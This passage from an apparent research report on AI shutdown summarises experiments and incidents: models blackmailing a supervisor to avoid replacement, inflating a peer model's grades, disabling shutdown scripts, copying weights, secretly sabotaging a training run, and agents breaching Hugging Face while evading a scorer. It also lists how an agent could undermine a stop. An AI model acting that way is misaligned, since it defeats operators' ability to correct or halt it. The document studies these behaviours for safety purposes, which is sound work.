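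### Blackmail under threat of replacement

A model can also pressure the person who orders the shutdown. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five that afternoon and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

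*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested sixteen models, and that some from several developers blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the blackmail rate among Claude models reached 96 per cent, for Opus 4. One comparison condition removed the most obvious motive by giving the model no goal to protect and including emails that described a replacement with the same priorities as its own. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

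Putting the off-switch out of the system's reach does not protect against blackmail, because blackmail acts on the second step of a shutdown, the decision that a halt is warranted. It can work whenever the person deciding has more to fear from the threat than from leaving the system on.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, compared with the earlier rate of 96 per cent. The significance of this result depends on how the company achieved it. Anthropic first trained a model on situations very similar to the test, using only responses in which the model had behaved well, but this lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to 3 per cent when the responses also included reasoning about the values at stake. Training the model to advise users who faced their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with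 about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though these conversations looked nothing like the test.

Anthropic prefers the last method because it is more likely to carry over to untested situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instead trained on invented situations of the same type as the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate was near zero after this training, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A perfect score on a well-known test may therefore reflect training for that test. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out circumstances in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

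### Protecting other models

An operator with too many AI agents to watch may have one AI system supervise another. In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, tested what happens when honest supervision would get the other system shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they placed a model in a fictional AI company, where it had to grade another model's work or manage the server files that held the other model's weights. The model learned about the other model from documents in its working environment, and nobody asked it to protect that model.

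All seven models tested protected the other model to some degree. Some inflated a failing model's marks to keep it above the shutdown threshold, some disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some copied the weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two models had cooperated well in the past, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. These are the highest rates across conditions, and typical rates were lower. The later conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and reports protective behaviour in all eight models.

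When the researchers varied the relationship between the two models, they found that models protected cooperative partners most, but also protected partners with whom past dealings had been hostile. They also compared how models treated their own shutdown with and without another model present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials on average when it knew of another model, and in 1 per cent when it did not. Testing the model alone might therefore greatly underestimate how often it would do this in a team of agents.

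Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out tasks that would get the other model shut down, calling them unethical, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. An operator notices an open refusal at once and can reassign the task. False scores are worse because they remove the warning that should have triggered the shutdown.

Song's team repeated part of the experiment with software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro again frequently copied out the weights. The behaviour therefore did not depend on laboratory software, though the company and the threatened model were still fictional.

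### Rates in ordinary work

These experiments all centre on a shutdown. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct in more ordinary settings in *The Shadow Self*. They had a language model write workplace scenarios that contained no malicious request and always left the agent a safe way to solve its problem. The smaller of their two sets contains 1,396 scenarios. Each scenario combines a motive for misconduct, such as saving effort or resisting shutdown, with a particular harmful act, such as deception or disclosing private data. A second language model judged whether the agent had committed the act, and agreed with human judges in 95 per cent of a sample of 60.

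The 21 agents committed the harmful act in an average of 20.9 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 15.8 per cent when the motive was resisting shutdown or restrictions, compared with 26.0 per cent when it was taking shortcuts. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models especially hard not to resist shutdown.

The 15.8 per cent is the share of agents that deceived someone, leaked data or did some other listed harm in a scenario about shutdown or restrictions, whether or not they interfered with an off-switch. It therefore cannot be compared directly with Grok 4's 72 per cent. The blackmail figures are closer to comparable because both measure the same kind of act. Blackmail occurred in 0.3 per cent of the scenarios that offered an opening for it, against up to 96 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. The models differ too, but much of the gap probably comes from Anthropic's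 scenario, which combined a deadline with a compromising secret.

Chen and colleagues also compared what a model says it would do with what it does. Asked to choose between a safe and a harmful course of action, GPT-4.1 chose the harmful one 13.5 per cent of the time. When it acted as an agent with tools, it took the harmful course in 20 per cent of scenarios. Developers who only ask a model whether it would accept shutdown may therefore overestimate how likely it is to comply.

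In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested Gemini models under more realistic conditions. A honeypot is a situation that offers an opportunity for misconduct to see whether anyone takes it. The researchers gave the models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software and saw no scheming under prompts that didn't encourage it. The models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt urged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal.

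Kahn reports that other researchers at the company came to a similar view. Models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal, and businesses almost never use such language. Song told Kahn that the experiments on protecting other models did not use such language either. Emphasis on the goal may explain part of the earlier results, but it does not explain the results of those experiments.

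None of these experiments tests for the opposite error, which is obeying a shutdown order from someone with no authority to give it. An agent that shut down for any stranger who claimed to be its owner would get a perfect score in the arithmetic task. This would be a serious fault in an agent that a hospital depended on, and training only for low resistance could make it worse. A fuller test would mix orders from people authorized to stop the agent with orders from impostors, and count both kinds of mistake.

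### Why models resist

Confusion explains part of the resistance in the arithmetic task. A team at Google DeepMind repeated the task with three leading models and explicitly told them to comply by continuing to request problems. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. But confusion is a poor explanation for Grok 4, which still resisted in 67 per cent of runs after the user told it to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished.

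A trained habit of finishing tasks fits that case better. A model with this habit should resist shutdown only when it would keep the model from finishing its task. When the DeepMind team asked models to shut down after they had finished, the models complied every time. This result is consistent with Russell's coffee argument, in which the machine stays on only to finish its task.

Neither confusion nor a habit of finishing tasks explains the results of the other experiments. Models that protected another model did so by spoiling the task their user had set, and most models in the 2025 experiment resorted to blackmail even without an assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 had a 96 per cent blackmail rate but never resisted shutdown in early runs of the arithmetic task. If it had a general disposition to resist, it should have resisted in both experiments.

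In a post quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic attributed the blackmail to imitation of "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The company says the model picked up the behaviour during its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training failed to remove it because that training was almost entirely chat, with no practice in using tools. Its evidence is that training on documents about its principles for Claude, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though this material was unrelated to the test. If training text can lower the rate that much, it may well have raised it in the first place. But the same training might also weaken a tendency that had another cause, so the result does not establish that imitation caused the blackmail.

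Song's team also considers imitation and, Rogelberg reports, a general aversion to harming other agents as possible explanations, but Song says they do not know the mechanism. Learning that a model was only playing a part would not be very reassuring, because a model with access to real servers could still make real copies of the weights.

Finally, if models have learned a drive to persist, they should resist more when they have more to lose from shutdown. This fits early runs of the arithmetic task, in which every model tested resisted more when warned that it would never run again. But when the DeepMind team told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, resistance vanished, the opposite of what a strong drive would produce. Gemini 3 Pro's resistance rate of 1 per cent when no other model was present is also evidence against a strong drive in that model. Models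 may still have a weak preference for staying on that gives way to clear instructions.

The DeepMind result also supports one prediction of the off-switch game, that a system should defer more readily to an order that comes with a good reason. None of these experiments varied how often the operator had been wrong, so the game's central prediction remains untested.

The right remedy depends on why a model resists shutdown. If the model is confused, a clear instruction is enough and is easy to add. If the behaviour comes from training, an instruction may fail in a situation its author did not foresee, and only further training or a mechanism the system cannot interfere with will help.

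### Newer models and the problem of recognised tests

Developers have since replaced the models tested in 2025, and the rates found then have not simply carried over to their successors. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One scenario tested whether an agent would accept a decision it had objected to. The agent's team at an AI company had approved a training run that would remove part of a model's capacity for introspection, and the agent had enough access to interfere.

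Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but each blocked or altered the work without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs and told the team. These results show a failure of corrigibility in models a year newer than those in the blackmail experiment, but not shutdown resistance in the strict sense, since nobody was halting the agent. Lynch and colleagues also found covert sabotage in a scenario where an agent faced shutdown, but they don't report how often it occurred.

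The researchers warn against ranking models by these numbers. They deliberately searched for failures and refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario in which it fails. The number of runs was also small. With twenty runs, a model that secretly sabotaged 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no secret sabotage.

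A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to interpret. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, models misbehaved more often when they stated in their reasoning that the situation was real. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 400 scenarios and counted harmful acts in 21.25 per cent when they told it the situation was real and 18.75 per cent when they told it the situation was simulated. The gap of ten scenarios could be chance.

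A model may resist shutdown less often because it suspects it is being tested, or more often because it treats the scenario as fiction and plays the villain. Researchers can count only the suspicions that a model writes down. Tasks drawn from real work reduce the problem, and Krakovna and colleagues found that their coding tasks rarely aroused suspicion. But a last-resort off-switch is meant for a system with a realistic chance of escaping its operator, and no one can stage that situation convincingly without creating a real risk of escape.

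A model that knows it is being tested can still act outside the test. According to Perez, the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to evade the automated scorer that graded them. The agents knew they were being tested, but they entered a real company's systems.

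## Where in a running AI system a stop can be applied

An operator who cannot rely on a model to accept shutdown can stop the programs, accounts or machines it acts through. Perez identifies at least six places to do this, and finds that a stop at any one of them leaves part of the activity running.

### The six sites and who controls them

In a common arrangement, a company builds an agent on another firm's model. The company's program runs on a rented server, sends requests to the model over the internet, and acts on the replies through accounts with email, payment and other services. The table draws on Perez for control and effects, and adds the expected side effects of each halt.

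| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What keeps running | Likely collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new output | Instructions already issued | Little if the provider blocks one customer, a great deal if it withdraws the model |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | Other software that shares the account |
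| The program's server | That company or a cloud operator | The program stops | The model, and whatever the program started elsewhere | Other software on the server |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with actions already under way | Every customer those servers support |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computation on those chips stops | Anything on other chips | All other work on the same chips |
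| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | All the equipment stops | Equipment elsewhere | Everything in the building, and perhaps the logs |

The entry for processors is partly hypothetical. Perez points out that export controls, the main restriction on AI chips today, govern who may acquire them and have no effect on a chip that is already running. Cloud companies have more practical control. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they can suspend a customer's account, restrict the customer's share of the processors or refuse to deploy a model. But the customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and cloud companies can't control computers on the customer's own premises.

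An operator who has chosen where to apply a stop must still choose how broad to make it. Feldgoise and colleagues describe narrow and broad measures at every level. On the network, for example, an operator can block a single internet address or cut the connections among many.

A narrower stop requires more information. An operator who knows that a harmful agent is on one of a thousand servers, but not which one, must either keep searching while the harm continues or halt all thousand. The control can also be too coarse to stop only the intended target. Anthropic withdrew its two models from everyone in June 2026 because the government's order covered only foreign nationals and the company could not sort its users by nationality.

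Some commercial products already work at the second site. MuleSoft's tool for halting agents blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that an agent needs, and Scribner quotes the company as saying the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but the block would not cover an account the agent had opened for itself or a password it had found elsewhere.

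Perez does not consider the list exhaustive, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI revealed another place to apply a stop, the channel between agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. Closing that channel would have made it harder for them to coordinate, though each agent would have kept running. The same incident showed that a target can sometimes stop an agent's actions against it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Such a defence protects only the organisation that mounts it, since the agents can still try elsewhere.

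For an agent that controls physical equipment, Perez proposes a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. In Perez's example, an agent lets an oven overheat when the only person home is a child with no account on the system.

### One agent, from the order to a safe state

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to buy supplies, and at 10 a.m. a manager orders a halt because it is buying far too much. By then the agent has placed 40 orders and arranged for an outside scheduling service to start another round of buying at 6 p.m. It has also started a simple script, running on a different company's server, that reorders goods whenever stock falls below a set level. The script has its own purchasing account and never calls the model.

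| Where the halt is applied | The 40 orders | The six o'clock round | The second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, for this customer only | Stand | Starts, but receives no output to act on | Keeps ordering |
| The agent's purchasing account | Stand | Starts, and may look for another way to buy | Keeps ordering |
| The agent's server | Stand | Fails, unless the program is running again elsewhere | Keeps ordering |
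| The model's servers, their processors or their power | Stand | Starts, but fails unless the program can switch to another model | Keeps ordering |

None of these halts affects the second program, because the agent has already given it everything it needs. Cutting power to the model's data centre would help the hospital no more than blocking the hospital's account with the model provider, and it would disrupt thousands of other customers.

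A better stop starts with the hospital group revoking every credential that can spend its money. Both programs then stop buying within minutes, including the one nobody has noticed yet. The machines keep running, so their logs survive. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what happened, and in this case they may be the only record that a second program exists. If the staff halted only the agent and took three hours to discover the second program, that program would place 30 more orders at a rate of ten an hour.

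Once the buying has stopped, the staff can copy the logs to a place the agent cannot alter and use them to find what it left behind. They cancel the six o'clock task, have the second program shut down, and then switch off the agent's own server. They ask suppliers to cancel whatever has not shipped. Somebody also has to take over the buying, because the hospital is not in a safe state if it runs out of gloves. The staff should check for new orders after six o'clock, because any copy of the scheduled task they missed would run then.

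The 40 orders are the hardest part to undo, because a halt at any site cannot reverse completed actions. Perez suggests delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a payment before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. If the hospital's orders became binding only after two hours, staff could withdraw everything the agent had bought since eight o'clock, but they would also wait two hours longer for urgent supplies. Perez would therefore limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

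Even this small case involves the hospital group, a model provider, two server companies, a scheduling service and the suppliers. Contracts may oblige each of them to help the hospital, but Perez found no AI law that obliges firms sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. One precedent for voluntary cooperation is the response to the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

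### Processors that run only with permission

An ordinary off-switch works only if a signal reaches the machine. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody can reliably send such a signal to chips in an unknown location that are shielded and disconnected from the internet. The proposed alternative is a deadman's switch, which halts the chip unless permission keeps arriving. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would work as follows:

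1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the licence is valid, adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance.
4. Each operation that the block authorises reduces the allowance by one.
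5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Having many blocks protects against physical tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

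With renewable permission, the system halts if the authorities are slow, undecided or unable to reach it, whereas with an ordinary switch it would keep running. An institutional rule that makes permission expire has much the same effect. Perez adds that the benefit depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. If a licence provides two days of normal use and the authoriser decides at a random moment to stop renewing, the chip runs for another day on average and two days at most. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that a chip might need a message every minute. A refusal would then take effect almost immediately, but a network fault lasting a few minutes would halt every chip that depended on that network. Petrie favours periods of days, which leave time to restore communications or deliver licences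 by another route.

That delay is longer if a chip sits idle, because the allowance counts operations and any unused part remains available for later. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so an authority that could also interrupt the power would not have to wait for it to run out. The authority would still have to wait for hidden chips, because it could not reach their power supply.

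The keys would become a target. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, which could include most of the world's AI chips. Petrie recommends secure backups and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to use a key. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that a misaligned AI might also use off-switch infrastructure to shut down other AI systems.

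Refusing a licence would also stop everything else on the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes a milder intervention, slowing chips down. This could let essential services continue at reduced speed, but a harmful agent on the same chips would continue too.

Little of this exists yet. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed chips that would need an "operating license" to work. Scribner reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that the center thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Petrie had earlier proposed a version in firmware, the basic software built into a device, which would use security hardware that chips already have. It would be the fastest kind to introduce, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single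 weak point. The embedded blocks are still only designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes such switches as largely theoretical, and quotes Petrie's warning that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to replace the old ones.

The design also has a gap that matters for escaped systems. Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, the scale of a large training project. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so an agent that obtained a few older or unlocked chips might be able to keep a copy of itself running even if every licensed data centre were shut down.

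### Copies beyond the operator's reach

Whoever downloads and runs a model's published weights controls the model and its servers, and usually the agent's program and connections. Controlling these four of the six sites makes it easier for that person to halt the agent. The original developer controls none of them. Anyone else who wants to stop a harmful copy has to use the remaining sites or rely on outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the server or the services the agent uses.

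Most people who run open models do no harm, so a stop rarely needs to reach every copy. It does if the model itself is dangerous, for instance because it spreads without human help. A nearly complete stop may then delay the spread only briefly. If responders removed 999 of 1,000 copies and the number of surviving copies doubled every day, there would be about 1,000 again in ten days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question how far AI could spread before an off-switch became infeasible.

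*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommended that countries including the United States, Britain and China jointly build a switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems everywhere. This would require closer monitoring of AI development and use, including checks on customers. The paper also proposed making cloud companies legally liable for agents on their hardware, but conceded that this would be less effective against rogue AIs that could easily manipulate or bypass the monitoring.

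Without such preparation, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide, can survive without human maintenance, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

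The first option is to damage electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer finds the effect on computers highly uncertain, partly because ordinary buildings provide some shielding. The damage to power grids could be enormous, and without credible warning other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. People might also weaken themselves more than the AI, since they would need electricity and communications to fight any of it that survived.

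Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still extremely disruptive, because financial systems, public safety and much critical infrastructure depend on it. It would also be very hard, because the internet has few central points of failure and the companies that run it are spread across many countries. A capable AI might find routes that people had not thought to close. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

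The third option is to release specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies. This would be more targeted, but Vermeer considers it speculative and warns that the tools might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent that situation. The conclusion does not cover smaller incidents. The analysis deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever responders can identify specific targets. Vermeer also told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

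Finding the systems to stop may be harder than stopping them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was reliable attribution of the attack, which would shape the international response.

### When the system does not have to cooperate

A stop requires the model's cooperation if it is an instruction to the model or relies on software the model can change. Models in the arithmetic experiment could bypass their shutdown because it ran on a machine whose command line they controlled. The model does not need to cooperate when a provider blocks an account, a cloud company switches off a server or an engineer cuts the power. Perez likewise proposes that an agent should have no say in whether a valid stop command applies to it and no means of disabling the mechanism that enforces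 it.

This independence depends on how the system is set up, and it has to hold at the moment of the stop. Revoking credentials works if the operator knows about every credential the agent has. Switching off a server works if the agent cannot start its program on another one. An agent with an administrator's password may be able to undo either measure. Stops applied to power or processors are the hardest for software to tamper with, but they halt only what runs in that place, so the operator has to know where every copy is.

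A capable system could undermine these conditions without disabling the shutdown switch. Well before anyone ordered a halt, it could copy itself, collect passwords or falsify the logs that responders would use to find it. It could also persuade someone to restart it, or give a licensing authority false evidence that renewal was safe. An operator can make much of this harder in advance by keeping a full list of the agent's accounts, denying it administrator rights, and storing its logs where it cannot change them. The operator can also rehearse a halt while the agent is doing harmless work and check whether anything it started is still running the next day.

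## How often real AI systems have been stopped, and by whom

Most AI systems that have done recorded harm kept running until the harm was complete. The evidence comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. The database also shows who usually stops AI systems. The records used in the study end in May 2026, just before several frontier systems were stopped. Companies and journalists have documented those later cases in much more detail, including how long the stops took and which steps failed.

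### Counting stops in 1,213 incidents

Perez took 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, used 80 to develop the coding rules, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. For every incident, each model read the database's summary and up to eight news reports without seeing the other's answers. When the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules registered before resolving the full set. Perez excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

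In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, and its driver died. A few weeks later, a security robot in a California shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the coding rules do not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. This rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, and that is coded as a stop.

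The 80 per cent includes incidents in which nobody tried to halt anything, so it does not measure how often off-switches fail. The database also collects things that went wrong, and an operator who halts a misbehaving system before it hurts anyone rarely makes the news. The true share of dangerous malfunctions that someone stops is therefore probably higher than one in five. However, Perez counted the remaining doubtful cases as stops, which raises the recorded share. Counting contested cases the opposite way would increase the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 per cent.

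In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models that did the coding agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, though Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

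The basic finding holds despite these doubts. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, nothing stopped the system in 82.6 per cent. It is much less certain what could have stopped it.

### Who made the stops, and what was missing elsewhere

Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops. In 76 cases a private organisation, usually the developer or operator, withdrew the system. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. Government agencies made 58 stops and courts 41, including a Brazilian court's order against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. The remaining 32 stops came from technical cut-offs inside the system, which are the closest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch.

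These numbers can understate the role of switches because Perez's categories record what led to each stop, not how it was carried out. When a company withdraws a chatbot, for example, somebody still has to turn it off. The database probably also undercounts automatic cut-offs the most, since one that works immediately may leave no harm to report.

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. Perez classed another 506 as lacking authority, meaning that the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use them or require their use. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to build the technology needed for a stop. The table breaks down these last two groups, 632 incidents in total, by the harm done and, separately, by the system's autonomy.

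| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems with no autonomy | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The number of missing authorities is high largely because Perez automatically counts harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as gaps in authority. Perez reasons that these cases mainly lack a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Perez concedes that reliable screening of such content is also not technically feasible, and that a reader who gave this more weight would call many of these gaps technical.

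The rule settled a disagreement between the coders in 78 of the 506 cases, and counting those 78 as technical lowers the share of missing authority from 80 to 68 per cent. But the coders also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in their written reasons for 249 cases. If all 249 were technical gaps, authority would be missing in only 257 of the 632 incidents, or 41 per cent. A deepfake that spreads online is also a poor guide to stopping a powerful AI system, because stopping a deepfake means halting the copying of a file.

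Even without deepfakes, it can be hard to tell whether nobody had the power to stop a system or somebody had it and declined to use it. Perez's typical example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scored how likely defendants were to reoffend. American courts heard challenges to it and let it continue, so one could equally say that they had the power to stop it and chose not to. The two coders disagreed about this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents, and Perez treated a disputed stop as available but unused by default.

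For agentic systems the balance is reversed, with technology missing in 30 of 35 incidents. Perez counts self-driving cars as agentic systems, and 15 of the 30 gaps involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. In the Tesla crash, the missing technology was a sensor system able to recognise the trailer in time. The car had brakes, but the first step in stopping, detecting the danger, failed, so a better off-switch would not have helped.

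An institution or a built-in cut-off stopped the system in 32 per cent of the incidents with agentic systems, compared with 18 per cent of those with systems that had no autonomy. Perez cannot say whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous, and the classification by autonomy was among the least reliable. The difference may partly arise because many of the agentic systems were vehicles, which regulators already had the power to take off the road.

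Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop or a correction. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed. Neither case closely resembles the resistance seen in laboratory experiments. The robotaxi delayed a stop, but it could have done so without understanding what the officer wanted, and Grok's operators were trying to change its answers, not halt it.

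The database contains only 120 incidents with agentic systems, most of them involving physical harm, and has no count of how often anyone tried to stop a system that could understand the attempt. The two cases in 1,213 therefore do not show that resistance is rare, and the data neither support nor contradict the laboratory rates.

### June 2026: a government order against two models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were both offline three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The two were the same model, but Fable 5 had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

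According to Nolan (2026), researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, got the model to give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. The next day officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

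Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Once the company had an order it felt bound to obey, it took less than five hours to withdraw a model that it described as serving hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic had the technical means to comply all day, but did so only after it received an export-control order, when persuasion and a deadline given by telephone had failed. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so better evidence does not explain why Anthropic complied. The company continued to argue that the demonstration had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

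Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts also disputed Amazon's alarm. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traces the shutdown partly to personality clashes. If the experts are right, the shutdown, though fast and complete, was unnecessary.

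The shutdown was also broader than the government had ordered, because Anthropic could not single out the foreign nationals the directive barred. American cyber-defenders working with Mythos therefore lost access too. Customers could still use the company's older models instead.

Perez points out that the stop ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The restart depended on evidence that a specific fault was gone, and few rules about stopping AI provide for restarting a system on that basis.

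No account of the episode describes the models resisting, and they had little opportunity to, because Anthropic stopped serving them from machines it controlled. The company itself was reluctant to do this until it was ordered to.

### July 2026: agents that nobody stopped in time

The intrusion into Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it make it possible to follow the company's decisions over two months:

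| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later response did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and taken control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
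| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to the intrusion | Stopped the test, blocked it from running again and cut network access |
| 23 July | Staff reported all work with the main model's family shut down | Locked up the models' weights |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it |
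| 29 July | Another version from the same family was still in light use | Shut it down |

The critical decision came on 27 June. Monitoring had worked, and responders had traced the alert to its source, but they did not think it warranted a halt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also singles out this moment. The test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, so signs that would have been alarming in other software may have looked like expected results. Although no customer depended on the test and the usual commercial reasons to keep a system running were weak, 22 days passed between the alert and the halt.

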